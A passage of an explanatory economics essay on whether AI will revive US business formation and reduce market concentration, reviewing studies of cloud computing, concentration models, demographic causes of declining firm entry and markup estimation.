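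AI could also reduce the minimum efficient scale, which is the smallest output at which a firm's average cost is close to its minimum. Small firms have high costs partly because it is hard to hire a fraction of a worker. Suppose a support worker costs $60,000 a year and can answer 15,000 queries. A company with that many queries pays $4 for each, while a startup that hires the same worker for 1,500 queries pays $40. The OECD quotes a vendor's estimate of 25 to 50 cents per query for an AI agent, against $3 to $6 for a person. If both companies pay 50 cents, the startup's disadvantage disappears. In practice AI would narrow the gap by less than this, because the startup could already have paid a freelancer by the hour, and because large companies can spread the expense of setting up an AI system over more queries.

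Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, applies this argument to one-person firms. In the Hoover Institution's podcast interview *AI Powered Business Formation* (2026), she starts from Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that firms exist because buying everything on the market is costly. A consultant who once needed colleagues to prepare slides, edit copy and do research can leave the firm and practise alone if AI does enough of that work. Her interviewer, Steven Davis, adds that hiring even one employee brings paperwork that a software subscription does not.

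If AI makes it efficient for firms to be smaller, the number of businesses could rise while the official entry rate falls, because that rate counts only firms with employees. A consultant who would once have opened an office with two assistants may now open it with none. Palagashvili finds it equally plausible that AI will bring more firms with a few staff, but she has not tested this.

New products encourage entry by raising the payoff rather than lowering the cost. In the invented example, if AI allows a product worth $4 million, an attempt is worth $200,000 and people will enter even at the old cost of $150,000. Bena and colleagues distinguish "AI-enabled" startups, which use AI to do familiar things more cheaply, from "AI-native" ones, which sell something built on AI, such as a design tool that works from a written description. The OECD note cites African lenders that use AI to judge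 borrowers by their phone use and transactions, which lets them lend to people without a credit history. New products are a better reason to expect lasting entry than cheaper bookkeeping is, because every competitor gets cheaper bookkeeping, while a new market has no established seller to displace.

The founder does not need to own a model to do any of this. She can rent one by the token, at prices that have so far fallen quickly, and stop paying if the product fails. According to the OECD note, renting helps newcomers only if suppliers offer access widely and on fair terms.

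AI could also make new firms easier to find. An assistant that compares every offer might recommend an unknown seller as readily as a famous brand, although a ranking biased toward established brands would make new firms harder to find.

The OECD also warns that small firms may struggle to pay the costs of adopting AI, which include training staff and connecting AI to old computer systems. But a new firm has no old systems to connect and no settled routines to change, so these costs are a heavier burden on small established firms than on new ones.

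### What cloud computing did for startups

Before 2006, an internet startup had to buy the servers, networking equipment and database software it would need if it succeeded, even though it would probably fail. In 2006, Amazon began to rent out storage and computing power in small amounts. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) uses this change to study what happens when starting a firm becomes cheaper. It examines nearly 9,000 American startups that received their first venture capital between 2002 and 2010, and compares industries that could use the cloud, such as software and online retail, with those that could not, such as drugs and semiconductors.

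First funding rounds in the cloud-using industries became about 20% smaller relative to those in other industries. The number of startups receiving a first round rose from about 375 a year to more than 700 in the cloud-using industries, and from about 350 to 450 in the others. Among startups that survived three years or more, however, total capital raised did not change. The cloud made it cheaper to test whether a business would work, but not to run one at scale. Renting servers costs more per unit than owning them, and Dropbox, which kept its customers' files on Amazon's machines for years, moved to its own once it was large.

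The saving also changed which founders got money. In an example from Ewens and colleagues, a startup that passes its first stage needs another $10 million for a 40% chance of a $100 million sale. Passing the first stage is therefore worth $30 million, the expected $40 million from a sale minus the further $10 million. Cutting the cost of the first stage from $4 million to $2 million lowers the minimum chance of passing that an investor needs from about 13% to about 7%.

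Investors did begin to back riskier startups. They funded younger and less experienced founders, took fewer board seats and abandoned more companies after the first round, an approach known as "spray and pray". More of the startups failed, but those that raised a second round had gained 15–20% more in value than comparable startups in the other industries. This suggests that the cheaper first stage brought in riskier ideas with large possible payoffs, not simply worse ones.

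The cloud precedent is good evidence against the claim that concentrated suppliers must discourage their customers, because startups multiplied while renting from Amazon, one of the largest companies in the world. It is much weaker evidence that AI will reverse the national decline. The increase was a few hundred venture-backed startups a year, while more than 400,000 employer firms open annually nationwide. Twelve years after Amazon launched its cloud service, the entry rate was still about 8%.

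*Economies before scale* followed a large sample of American manufacturing plants from 2006 to 2014 and found some evidence that the cloud had benefits outside software. Young plants that rented information technology were more likely to survive and grew faster, whereas investing in their own equipment made them more likely to fail. Better-run plants may have been more likely to rent, so the cloud may not have caused all of the difference. AI could still be useful to more new businesses than the cloud was, because nearly all of them have to write letters, keep accounts and find customers, while few ever needed a room full of servers.

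### Who expects a reversal

*New Business Formation is Surging–Again*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, credits the latest rise in new businesses to a "devolution of power", in which one person with online payments, cloud software and AI can do what once took a small staff. The post suggests that the United States may be in the early stages of an "experimental economy", where far more people test ideas and some of their firms grow very large.

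Academic economists make narrower claims. Bena and colleagues estimate that startup formation rose 20% more in industries highly exposed to AI, and they think AI is creating markets as well as cutting costs. Gallacher (2026) finds in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* that the timing of American business applications is consistent with lower entry costs, but cannot rule out other causes. Palagashvili is equally cautious about her evidence on solo businesses. In China, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) find in *AI as "Co-founder"* that small firms accounted for the entire surge in registrations after ChatGPT's release.

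The payroll provider Gusto, which has an interest in the subject, reports in *Leaner Startups, More Founders* that 30% of entrepreneurs say AI has made it easier to start a business, and argues that a larger number of firms could make up for smaller teams. Yet Gusto's *2026 New Business Formation* (2026) describes AI as lowering the cost and time of starting a business, not as creating entrepreneurs who would otherwise not exist. If that is right, AI has made starting a business easier for people who were going to do it anyway, which would not raise the entry rate.

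Citadel Securities' *AI-merican Exceptionalism* estimates that the increase in new businesses already makes up for their smaller teams. It multiplies business formation by the median headcount of startups at their seed round, an early sale of shares to investors. Most new businesses never have a seed round, so the result is a weak measure of total jobs. According to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs*, that median fell from five employees to four in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. This seems too soon for AI to have been the main reason, and Citadel also mentions rising interest rates as a reason.

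Truth on the Market's *AI Entrepreneurialism and the Next Technological Ecosystem* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on policy. In its account, the early semiconductor industry produced thousands of firms under a healthy licensing regime and a competitive market, but regulation could leave AI to a few large incumbents.

### Cheaper imitation and stronger incumbents

AI that helps a founder build a product also helps competitors copy it. Suppose the $2 million payoff in the invented example consists of $500,000 a year for the four years before competitors catch up. If AI lets them catch up in one year, success is worth $500,000, and a 5% chance of it is worth $25,000. That is less than the $60,000 cost of trying, even though that cost has fallen by more than half. The head start has to last about two years and five months for the attempt to break even.

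The company that copies a startup's product may well be an established one. If a startup sells a clever invoice reader, an accounting-software firm can use AI to build its own and give it to a million existing customers at no extra charge. Those customers benefit and prices fall, but no new firm has opened. Prices can therefore fall in industries exposed to AI even if the entry rate falls too.

The OECD adds that large firms can more easily pay for AI systems upfront and may buy up promising competitors. Products may also become harder to tell apart if everyone relies on the same general tools. This is how AI reduces entry in the model by Turegeldinova and colleagues. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds signs of both openings for smaller firms and advantages for firms that already have stronger capabilities, based on data on firms' exposure to generative AI.

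This objection is serious, but the entry rate can rise as long as entrants' profits last long enough to cover the lower cost of entry, and when a firm closes early, another can take its place. A harder problem is that the free-entry condition determines how many firms a market can support, not how many open each year. Suppose a town has 100 firms, and eight close and eight open every year. If cheaper entry allows the town to support 120, openings will exceed closures while the number grows, and the entry rate might reach 12%. Once the town has 120 firms, the rate falls back to 8%, unless firms have also begun to close faster or the cost of entry keeps falling.

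Therefore, for the entry rate to return to its 1980 level of 13% and stay there, either costs would have to fall repeatedly over a long period or about one firm in eight would have to close each year. That much turnover would count as greater dynamism on the usual measures, but customers would benefit only if the new firms were better than the ones they replaced.

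## The case that concentration will first rise and then fall

AI may help large firms first and smaller ones later. Concentration would then rise before falling, and its direction from here would depend on how many firms already use AI. The fullest version of this argument is in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In its model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. Firooz, Leduc and Liu put the share of American firms using AI at about 18%, so they expect concentration to fall from here.

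### Who adopts AI in the model

The model economy has a fixed number of firms, each selling its own variety of a product. More productive firms have lower costs and grow larger.

Larger firms also have more market power, because their customers are slower to leave when prices rise. If q is a firm's output relative to a typical firm's, then, with the values Firooz and colleagues use,

elasticity = 7.21 × q^(−0.24)

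markup = elasticity / (elasticity − 1)

The elasticity is the percentage of sales a firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. A firm of typical size loses about 7.2% and charges a markup of 1.16. A firm twice that size loses 6.1% and charges a markup of 1.20.

A firm must pay a fixed cost to use AI, for example to reorganise production and train staff. It then needs fewer ordinary workers but must hire some who can operate the AI. The savings grow with output, so only firms above a certain level of productivity adopt AI.

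In the model, a separate industry makes the AI from data and energy. Energy is in fixed supply, so an AI boom makes it more expensive. Data are a by-product of ordinary production, and every firm sells its data to the AI developers. Each developer charges a markup of 1.5, but anyone can become a developer by paying an entry cost, so the model leaves out the monopoly supplier that Athey and Scott Morton studied.

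### Why large firms gain first

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system costs a company $500,000 a year to run and cuts its other costs by 10%. A company with $20 million in other costs would save $2 million, so it adopts the system. One with $3 million would save only $300,000, so it doesn't.

If AI gets cheaper and the saving rises to 12%, the large company gains another $400,000 and can cut its prices to win customers, an effect Firooz and colleagues call the AI-usage channel. The small company would save $360,000, still too little to justify adopting AI. Once the saving reaches 17%, it would save $510,000, so it adopts. Its costs drop by 17% in one step, while the large company's fall only slightly further, so the small company takes back some of the market through what they call the AI-adoption channel.

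Every fall in the price of AI has both effects. When few firms use AI, the firms close to adopting it are also few and fairly large, so the usage channel dominates. As AI gets cheaper, the minimum size at which firms adopt it falls towards that of an ordinary firm, and each price cut brings in more new users than the last.

Concentration also rises and then falls if the fixed cost of installing AI falls instead of the cost of running it. A lower fixed cost does little for firms that have already paid it. The paper measures concentration as the largest tenth of firms' share of sales. The first new adopters are still in that group, so their growth raises its share, while later adopters are outside it and their growth reduces its share. The 15% turning point probably depends partly on this measure. Concentration still rises and falls when Firooz and colleagues use the share of the top 1% instead,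 but the peak may come at a different adoption rate.

They also test the pessimists' worry about company data by letting firms improve their AI with their own records. Large firms have more records, but concentration still falls in the end. However, the weight given to those records is an assumption, and a much larger weight might change the result.

### Why markups can keep rising

When AI lowers a firm's costs, the firm passes only part of the saving on to its customers. Suppose a typical firm's unit cost falls from $10 to about $8.75 while nothing changes at other firms. Under the formula above, its price falls from $11.61 to about $10.46, its sales double, and its markup rises from 1.16 to 1.20.

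Cheaper AI has this effect on every firm that uses it, so in the model the average markup keeps rising even after small adopters begin to take sales from the largest firms. If the fixed cost falls instead, existing users' costs barely change and later adopters are smaller firms with lower markups, so the average markup eventually falls. A rise in markups is therefore poor evidence that AI is entrenching the largest firms.

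Market power also leads firms to produce less than would be best for their customers, and a subsidy can partly correct this. Firooz and colleagues find that the best subsidy is about 3% of the revenue of firms that use AI, which benefits households as much as a 0.35% rise in consumption. A larger subsidy draws in less productive firms and eventually lowers productivity. If firms can improve AI with their own data, the best rate is about 4%.

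The subsidy reduces the top tenth's share of sales, but it also raises the average markup, and much of the money goes to large, productive firms. Its benefit comes mainly from getting those firms to produce more, so it would be a strange policy for someone who wants more startups. The model also assumes that the government can fund the subsidy with a tax that changes nobody's behaviour. The distortions from a real tax could offset much of a 0.35% gain.

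### The evidence from industries

Firooz and colleagues also look for the pattern in American data. They measure AI by the share of online job adverts that ask for AI skills, which rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to more than 2.5% in 2025. They test whether industries where this share grew faster also became more concentrated, using sales figures from Compustat, a database of listed companies. They control for differences between broad sectors and for each industry's initial sales, employment and wages.

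The table shows how much more each outcome rose in industries where the AI share grew one standard deviation more. The Herfindahl index is the sum of firms' squared market shares, so it is higher when a few firms dominate.

| Outcome | 2010–2018, industries with at least five firms | 2019–2025, industries with at least five firms | 2010–2018, all industries | 2019–2025, all industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
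| Top firm's share of sales | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.056 | −0.018 |
| Herfindahl index (log) | 0.262 | 0.006 | 0.204 | −0.025 |
| Markup (log) | 0.052 | 0.042 | −0.002 | 0.035 |
| Number of industries | 88 | 86 | 170 | 160–161 |

From 2010 to 2018, the top firm's share rose about eight percentage points more in industries where the AI share grew one standard deviation faster. Tania Babina and colleagues had already found a similar link for those years. The link disappears after 2019, and the later estimate's standard error of 0.013 is small enough to rule out a link nearly as strong as the earlier one.

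The link did disappear, but the model is only one possible explanation. The later period includes the pandemic, which moved sales between companies for reasons unrelated to AI. Job adverts may also have become a worse measure of AI use, because a company that wanted AI in 2015 usually had to hire people to build it, whereas by 2024 it could buy a subscription. A worse measure would weaken the measured link even if AI still favoured large firms. The link with markups persisted, however, which suggests that the measure still carries some information.

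The markup results are less consistent than Firooz and colleagues suggest. Across the full set of industries, there was no link before 2019, yet they describe the link as positive throughout and infer that AI spread because it became cheaper and better, not because adoption costs fell. They also measure markups simply by comparing sales with the cost of goods sold, so a company's measured markup can rise when it replaces production workers with software that its accounts list as overhead.

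### Has the United States passed the peak?

The 15% figure comes from calibration, which means choosing a model's numbers so that it reproduces certain facts. Firooz and colleagues take most of their values from earlier studies or assume them, then set the last five to match five facts about the economy. One of those facts is the 18% adoption rate, but the fitted model produces only 15.2%, right at the peak. The claim that the United States is already past the turning point therefore relies on comparing the real adoption rate with a curve from a model that doesn't quite reproduce it. More adoption would still lower concentration in the model, but a margin of three percentage points is too small to show which side of the peak the country is on.

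The adoption rate also depends heavily on the survey question. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. By late 2025 the rate was about 10%. That November the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the rate rose to about 18%. The new question thus moved the measured US rate from below the turning point to above it.

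Newer and broader measures are higher still. The rate on the new question had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. More than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of executives in which firms that use AI employ 78% of the workforce. He attributes much of the gap between the surveys to how heavily they weight large employers.

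Much of this use is light. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 65% of firms whose workers use AI limit it to three tasks or fewer. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A plumber who drafts emails with a chatbot counts as an adopter in the Census survey but hardly fits the model, in which a firm that adopts AI immediately produces more and employs more people. If only deeper use counts, US adoption may still be well below 15%, and concentration could rise further.

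The timing of the regression results also fits the model poorly. As measured by the old Census question, adoption was still around 10% or lower through late 2025. That is below the level at which the model has concentration peaking, so more AI should still have meant more concentration. Yet the link between the two had already disappeared in the regressions for 2019–2025 as a whole. Either concentration depends on a broader kind of AI use than the question measured, or something outside the model weakened the link.

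Concentration can fall only if small firms adopt AI too. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose only among firms with at least 20 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), but later Census figures show it rising among smaller firms as well.

In another model, AI can both raise and lower concentration without a turning point in adoption. Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, assume that raw data can overwhelm a firm that lacks the AI to process it. Better AI therefore helps firms with a lot of data, while access to data that others have already processed lets firms with little AI compete. In the model, concentration depends on whether AI or access to processed data improves faster, so it could fall and later rise again.

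### Concentration and entry are different things

Firooz and colleagues often use "entry" to mean that an existing small firm has started to use AI. In their model, the number of firms that sell ordinary goods is fixed, and only AI developers can enter. The model compares end states of the economy, with no firm births or closures in between, so it has no entry rate for the industries that use AI.

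Concentration can fall without any new firms entering. If 20 mid-sized firms in an industry of 100 adopt AI and the ten largest firms' share of sales drops from 60% to 50%, the industry is less concentrated but has the same 100 firms. Entry and concentration can also rise together. Firooz and colleagues report that, in the work of Mihet and colleagues, cheaper computing after the launch of Amazon's cloud service favoured large, data-rich firms and raised concentration. Ewens and colleagues found that the same service greatly increased the number of venture-backed startups.

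The model still has some bearing on founders, because new firms usually start small and, in the model's early phase, small firms lose customers to larger rivals that use AI. Founders would probably do better once AI is cheap enough to use from the first day, as long as their competitors' use of it leaves them enough profit.

### How new industries age

*The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2026) presents a model centered on entry, in which the order is almost the reverse, with concentration starting low and rising later. A new technology creates an industry, and many small firms quickly enter. Occasionally one of them discovers how to produce at large scale and low cost. As these large firms accumulate, the remaining small ones leave, until only a few large firms are left. The American car industry had two decades of heavy entry, followed by a wave of closures, and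 had become concentrated by about the Second World War.

The cost difference between small and large firms determines how sharp the cycle is. If their costs are the same, the number of firms stays constant. In one of Beraja and Buera's examples, small firms' unit costs are twice those of large ones. As many small firms as possible then stay in the industry, because each has a chance of becoming large. Once the last place for a large firm is taken, the remaining small firms all leave at once. With smaller cost differences, entry can even speed up shortly before the closures, because later entrants have a shorter wait before they might become large.

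The two models can both be right, because Beraja and Buera study firms that sell a new technology and Firooz and colleagues study firms that use it. Small insurers could gain on large ones while most AI startups fail. A boom in AI startups is weak evidence of a lasting recovery in entry, because even industries that end up with three firms begin with a boom. The national entry rate would stay high only if new industries kept appearing as older ones matured.

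Beraja and Buera apply the model to venture-backed firms in 155 digital and AI industries. In almost all of them, the number of active firms peaked only recently, which suggests the industries are still young. In the median industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size is about 40 times as large as one at the 10th percentile, compared with 33 times for carmakers when their number peaked. Beraja and Buera take the larger gap as a sign that founders are competing mainly for the chance to dominate later.

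That comparison is too rough to support a strong conclusion. The startup data only group firms into broad employment bands, the highest covering 251 to 10,000 people, while the car data count vehicles sold. The car data also miss many small manufacturers. They show about 55 firms at the peak, but another source shows about 275, so the true gap among carmakers was probably wider than 33.

Beraja and Buera conclude that a government can often wait before subsidising new firms. If founders enter mainly for the chance to dominate, the government can instead promise to help small firms if the industry becomes too concentrated. The promise may not be credible, because attracting founders today can require promising a larger subsidy than the government will later want to pay. In that case the government has to step in earlier. It also has to do so, or credibly threaten to, if the first large firm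 can block its rivals.

Waiting to subsidize small firms also works only if they can still make the discovery that turns them into large ones. If the leaders' data, or AI models that help build their successors, put that discovery out of reach, a late subsidy would keep small firms open but give them little chance of catching up.

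## Whether slow population growth, not technology, sets the entry rate

Several economists attribute the long decline in firm entry to slower growth in the number of workers, rather than to the changes in technology and competition discussed so far. Growth in the American labour force fell from about 2.5% a year around 1980 to 1.1% a year in 2005–2007. If that slowdown explains most of the fall in entry, AI may affect entry less than either optimists or pessimists expect.

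Slower population growth also fits the international pattern, since population growth has slowed in almost all major economies and entry has fallen in many of them. Peters (2024), in *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism*, therefore names it and information technology as the most likely causes.

### How the number of workers limits the number of firms

The imaginary town has 100 employer firms and 1,000 workers, or ten workers per firm. Suppose eight firms close each year and average size stays at ten. If the number of workers grows by 2.5%, the town needs 102.5 firms to employ them. Only 92 are left after the closures, so 10.5 must open, and the entry rate is 10.5%. If the number of workers grows by 0.5%, the town needs 100.5 firms and the entry rate is 8.5%.

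More generally, the number of firms grows at the entry rate minus the exit rate. It also equals the number of workers divided by average firm size, so it grows at roughly the growth rate of the labour force minus the growth rate of average size. Setting these equal gives:

entry rate = exit rate + labour-force growth − growth in average firm size

The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds regardless of why people start firms. If the town's 25 extra workers all joined existing firms, average firm size would grow by 2.5%, entry would stay at 8% and the formula would still hold. The demographic explanation therefore needs a reason why existing firms don't grow by hiring the extra workers.

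The usual reason is free entry. Firms become harder to run as they expand, so existing firms would hire many more workers only if wages fell. But lower wages would make new firms more profitable, and founders would keep entering until wages recovered. Existing firms would then have no reason to hire more than before.

Labour-force growth raises entry less if good founders are scarce. In *Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit*, Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin (2019) let the cost of starting a firm rise with the number of people who try, at about the rate that earlier research suggests. The effect of labour-force growth on entry then shrinks by about a quarter. More people also means more customers, and Moody's Analytics notes in *Firm Startups Population Growth and Domestic Migration* (2017) that demand could also explain the link between population and startups.

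### Why older firms make the decline larger

Between 1978 and 2014 the entry rate fell by about six percentage points, but labour-force growth fell by only about two. Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania (2022), in *From Population Growth to Firm Demographics*, attribute the rest of the fall in entry to the ageing of firms.

Young firms close far more often than old ones. In the Census data, 22% of firms close at age one, about 10% at age five and 4% after age 25. Suppose 15% of young firms and 5% of old ones close each year. If half of all firms are young, 10% of all firms close each year. If a shortage of startups cuts the young share to 30%, only 8% close. Fewer firms then need replacing, so entry drops by another two percentage points.

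Older firms are also larger. A new firm has about six employees on average, and a firm more than 25 years old has about 82. While the stock of firms is ageing, average size keeps growing, and existing firms employ people who would otherwise have worked at startups. Hopenhayn and colleagues use the identity to divide up the fall in their model:

| Change between 1978 and 2014 | Effect on the entry rate, percentage points |
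|---|---|
| Slower labour-force growth | −1.88 |
| Lower exit rate | −1.81 |
| Faster growth in average firm size | −2.11 |
| Change in the labour used to set up firms | −0.28 |
| Total | −6.08 |

The ageing of firms can also raise concentration. The share of employment in firms with at least 250 workers rose from 51.6% to 57.3%, but it fell slightly among firms of the same age. By this measure, concentration rose because more firms were old. However, the measure covers employment across the whole economy, so it is weak evidence of whether a few sellers dominate a particular industry.

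The baby boom accounts for 55% of the modelled fall in entry. The number of new firms surged as the boomers started work, so in 1978 the country had unusually young firms and a high entry rate. By 2014 the many surviving firms were old. Hopenhayn and colleagues estimate that about 1.5 percentage points of the 1978 entry rate would have disappeared even if the labour force had kept growing at its 1978 pace. The 13% entry rate of 1980 is therefore a demanding benchmark for any recovery, with or without AI.

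### How much of the decline demography explains

Hopenhayn and colleagues fit their model to facts about American firms in 1978–1983, then vary only labour-force growth, using its path since 1940. The model reproduces the swings in firm entry around the Second World War, the apparent rise before 1978 and the fall afterwards.

Peters and Walsh (2022) run a similar experiment in *Population Growth and Firm-Product Dynamics*, using a model in which firms invent products and take markets from each other. They match it to the United States in 1980 and then slow labour force growth as it slowed in reality. In the model, entry and exit fall almost exactly as in the data, though average firm size rises too slowly. Markups rise by only about 1%, so demography explains little of the large increases that some economists have estimated.

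Karahan and colleagues study 1979–2007, which leaves out the Great Recession. They fit their model only to patterns that stayed stable over those years, such as how often firms of a given age close. Their result depends on how they measure the supply of workers.

| Study | Years | Measure of labour supply | Share of the fall in entry explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karahan and colleagues | 1979–2007 | Population aged 20–64 | About a third |
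| Karahan and colleagues | 1979–2007 | Labour force | About 60% |
| Hopenhayn and colleagues | 1978–2014 | Labour force | All of it (6.1 points in the model, 5.6 in the data) |
| Peters and Walsh | 1980 to the mid-2010s | Labour force | Nearly all |

The working-age population depends mostly on births decades earlier, which the business climate of the 1990s could not have changed. The labour force also reflects people's decisions to look for work, such as those behind the end of the long rise in women's employment, and these decisions may respond to the economy. Hopenhayn and colleagues think this matters little, because changes in participation among different groups largely offset each other.

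Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin attributed roughly two-thirds of the decline to demography in an earlier draft, about 60% in the 2021 revision and roughly half in the published article, *Demographic Origins of the Start-up Deficit* (2024).

Their work also has the best evidence that population growth causes a higher startup rate. States with growing populations have more startups, but this correlation is weak evidence of causation because a booming state attracts both workers and founders. Karahan and colleagues therefore use only the part of population growth that they can predict from each state's birth rate 20 years earlier, or from old migration routes combined with population growth in distant states. They estimate that one extra percentage point of working-age population growth raises the startup rate by 1.19 percentage points. The two methods give similar results when used separately, and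 the estimate barely changes when they compare states within detailed industries.

If that figure holds for the whole country, slower growth in the working-age population explains about a third of the fall in entry up to 2007, and slower labour-force growth explains nearly 60%. This range seems more trustworthy than the claims to explain all of it. The other two models show only that slower labour-force growth could have produced the whole decline.

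### The case against other causes

In the long run average firm size is stable, so by the identity the entry rate depends only on labour-force growth and the exit rate. If labour-force growth hadn't changed, the entry rate could have fallen only as much as the exit rate did. But between 1978 and 2014 the entry rate fell by 5.6 percentage points and the exit rate by 1.6.

If higher barriers to entry explained the fall in firm entry, startups should also have become larger, because only more promising businesses would be worth starting. In the model of Karahan and colleagues, the cost of starting a firm would have to rise by 123% to produce the fall by itself, and the average startup would then have about three more employees. The actual average stayed at about six employees throughout 1979–2007.

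Hopenhayn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about higher entry costs. They also find that slower diffusion of knowledge produces far too large a rise in concentration. This is a weak test, though, because their model represents diffusion only as the speed at which differences in firm size fade. They accept that such forces may have added to the effect of demography.

### What population growth leaves unexplained

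Entry fell within every major sector, which counts against explanations based on one industry's rules or technology. Marginal Revolution's *Declining Labor Force Growth Explains Declining Dynamism* (2019) argues that the decline was too widespread for regulation to be the cause, and that labour-force growth affects the whole economy. But the entry rate fell by 0.38 points a year in construction and by only 0.11 in finance, insurance and property, so something besides the national labour force also affected entry.

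High tech is a clearer exception. Its entry rate peaked around 2000, after labour-force growth had been slowing for two decades. The sector has only about 4% of firms, so it hardly affects the national entry rate, but it contributed heavily to the productivity boom of the 1990s and the slowdown that followed. Demography also doesn't explain why the fastest-growing young firms lost their lead over other firms after 2000. In the models of Karahan and colleagues and Hopenhayn and colleagues, slower population growth reduces the number of young firms but doesn't change how they grow. In Peters and Walsh's model, surviving firms grow larger than before because fewer new firms take products from them.

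Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and their co-authors found in 2020 that a firm whose productivity rose would hire fewer extra workers than a similar firm had in the 1980s. Karahan and colleagues reply that, in an earlier version of their model, raising the cost to firms of changing their workforce hardly affected the startup rate. That is a fair defence of their account of entry, but dynamism also includes job reallocation, the movement of jobs between firms. Hopenhayn and colleagues estimate that the ageing of firms explains only 32% of the fall in job reallocation.

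The surge after 2020 is the clearest evidence that entry can rise for reasons other than population growth. The entry rate reached 8.9% in 2021, while population growth, as Peters notes, was reaching historic lows. The identity still held because new and existing firms became smaller and closures later increased. However, the entry rate rose by about one percentage point, compared with a long-run decline of about five. Population growth therefore does not set the entry rate from year to year, but it may still explain the longer decline.

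### How AI could still change the entry rate

AI doesn't change how many people were born 20 years ago, but it could change the other parts of the identity, the exit rate and average firm size. With an exit rate of 8% and labour-force growth of 0.5%, the entry rate is 8.5% if average firm size is constant. If AI makes the average firm shrink by 1% a year, the entry rate rises to 9.5% with the same labour-force growth.

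Entry stays higher only while the average firm keeps shrinking. The average firm had 20 employees in 1980 and 24 in 2018. If that number fell by 1% a year, it would return to 20 in about 18 years, and the extra percentage point of entry would disappear if the decline then stopped. Raising the entry rate from 9% to 13% through smaller firm size alone would require a decline of 4% a year, which would leave the average firm with about 16 employees after a decade. A somewhat slower decline might be enough, because a wave of new firms would lower the average age of firms and raise the exit rate.

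The people who leave existing firms must also find work at other employers, since a freelancer without staff doesn't count as an employer firm. The labour force is only a stand-in for the number of people firms employ. If AI cut total employment at firms by 1% a year while firms stayed the same size, the entry rate would be one percentage point lower, just as if the population had grown more slowly.

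Cheaper entry could have a more lasting effect through exit, because it increases competition and makes weak firms close sooner. In Karahan and colleagues' model, cutting entry costs by about 55% would undo the 123% increase and restore the 2.9 percentage points that the increase took off the entry rate. It is less clear whether the same cut would have as large an effect starting from today's costs.

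AI agents might act like extra workers. If existing firms can't manage much more labour, human or artificial, new firms would form to use it. But AI could also make large organisations easier to run, so that they absorb the extra labour themselves. Agents also don't buy haircuts or restaurant meals, so they would not replace the customers that a growing population brings.

### What data would separate the explanations

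Economists could repeat the state-level method for the years after ChatGPT's release. They would use past births to predict how much each state's labour force should have grown, subtract the expected effect on entry, and check whether the remaining change in entry was larger in industries where AI does more of the work. AI should affect those industries more, whereas population growth should affect most industries in a state. The test has to wait for more recent Census counts of new firms.

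Comparing firms of the same age would help too. In the models of Karahan and colleagues and Hopenhayn and colleagues, population growth has almost no effect on the size of startups or the closure rate at each age. In the model of Peters and Walsh, slower population growth makes firms of a given age less likely to close. If AI is making entry cheaper, startups should be smaller and firms of a given age should close more often.

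A slow rise in the national entry rate would not by itself show that AI was responsible. Hopenhayn and colleagues project that entry will recover by about one percentage point by 2060, despite slower labour-force growth, as the many firms left from the baby boom close. A rise of that size within a few years, concentrated in industries that use AI heavily, would be much harder to attribute to demography.

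## Whether markups and concentration really rose

Slower population growth may explain much of the fall in firm entry, but it explains little of the measured rise in markups. In the best-known estimate, the average American markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The argument that AI will extend a long rise in market power relies on that estimate and on similar figures for concentration. Economists now dispute how large the rise was, and whether the industries where markups rose most also lost the most dynamism.

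### How economists estimate a markup

Companies don't report their marginal cost, so De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, infer markups from what firms spend on variable inputs, meaning those they can adjust within a year, such as materials and labour:

markup = output elasticity × sales / spending on the variable input

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when a firm uses 1% more of its variable inputs. Suppose it is 0.85 for a firm that has sales of $100 million and spends $70 million on variable inputs. Using 1% more of them costs $700,000 and raises output by 0.85%, which is worth $850,000 at the current price. The extra goods sell for 0.85 / 0.70 = 1.21 times what they cost to make, so the markup is 1.21.

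The method needs no information about customers or competitors, so economists can apply it to a whole economy, but it does need the right elasticity. If the company's variable spending fell to 53% of sales and the elasticity stayed at 0.85, the markup would rise to 1.60. If the elasticity also fell, to 0.64, the markup would stay at 1.21.

De Loecker and colleagues apply the formula to the accounts of listed American companies from 1955 to 2016. These are fewer than 10,000 of the country's six million firms, but in 2000 they employed 29% of private-sector workers. The variable input is "cost of goods sold", the accounting line for materials, production labour and energy.

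The median firm's markup did not rise, but the markup at the 90th percentile went from 1.5 to 2.5. About two-thirds of the increase in the average came from sales moving to firms with high markups. Suppose some firms have a markup of 1.1 and others 2.0. If the second group's share of sales grows from 10% to 30%, the average rises from 1.19 to 1.37, even though no firm has changed its markup.

The average markup also depends on how firms are weighted. De Loecker and colleagues weight firms by sales, which favors high-markup firms because their sales are large relative to their costs. Weighting by cost of goods sold halves the rise. Some economists prefer cost weights because they better reflect the harm markups do to consumers, but cost weights hide the shift of sales towards high-markup firms.

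### Whether overhead is a variable cost

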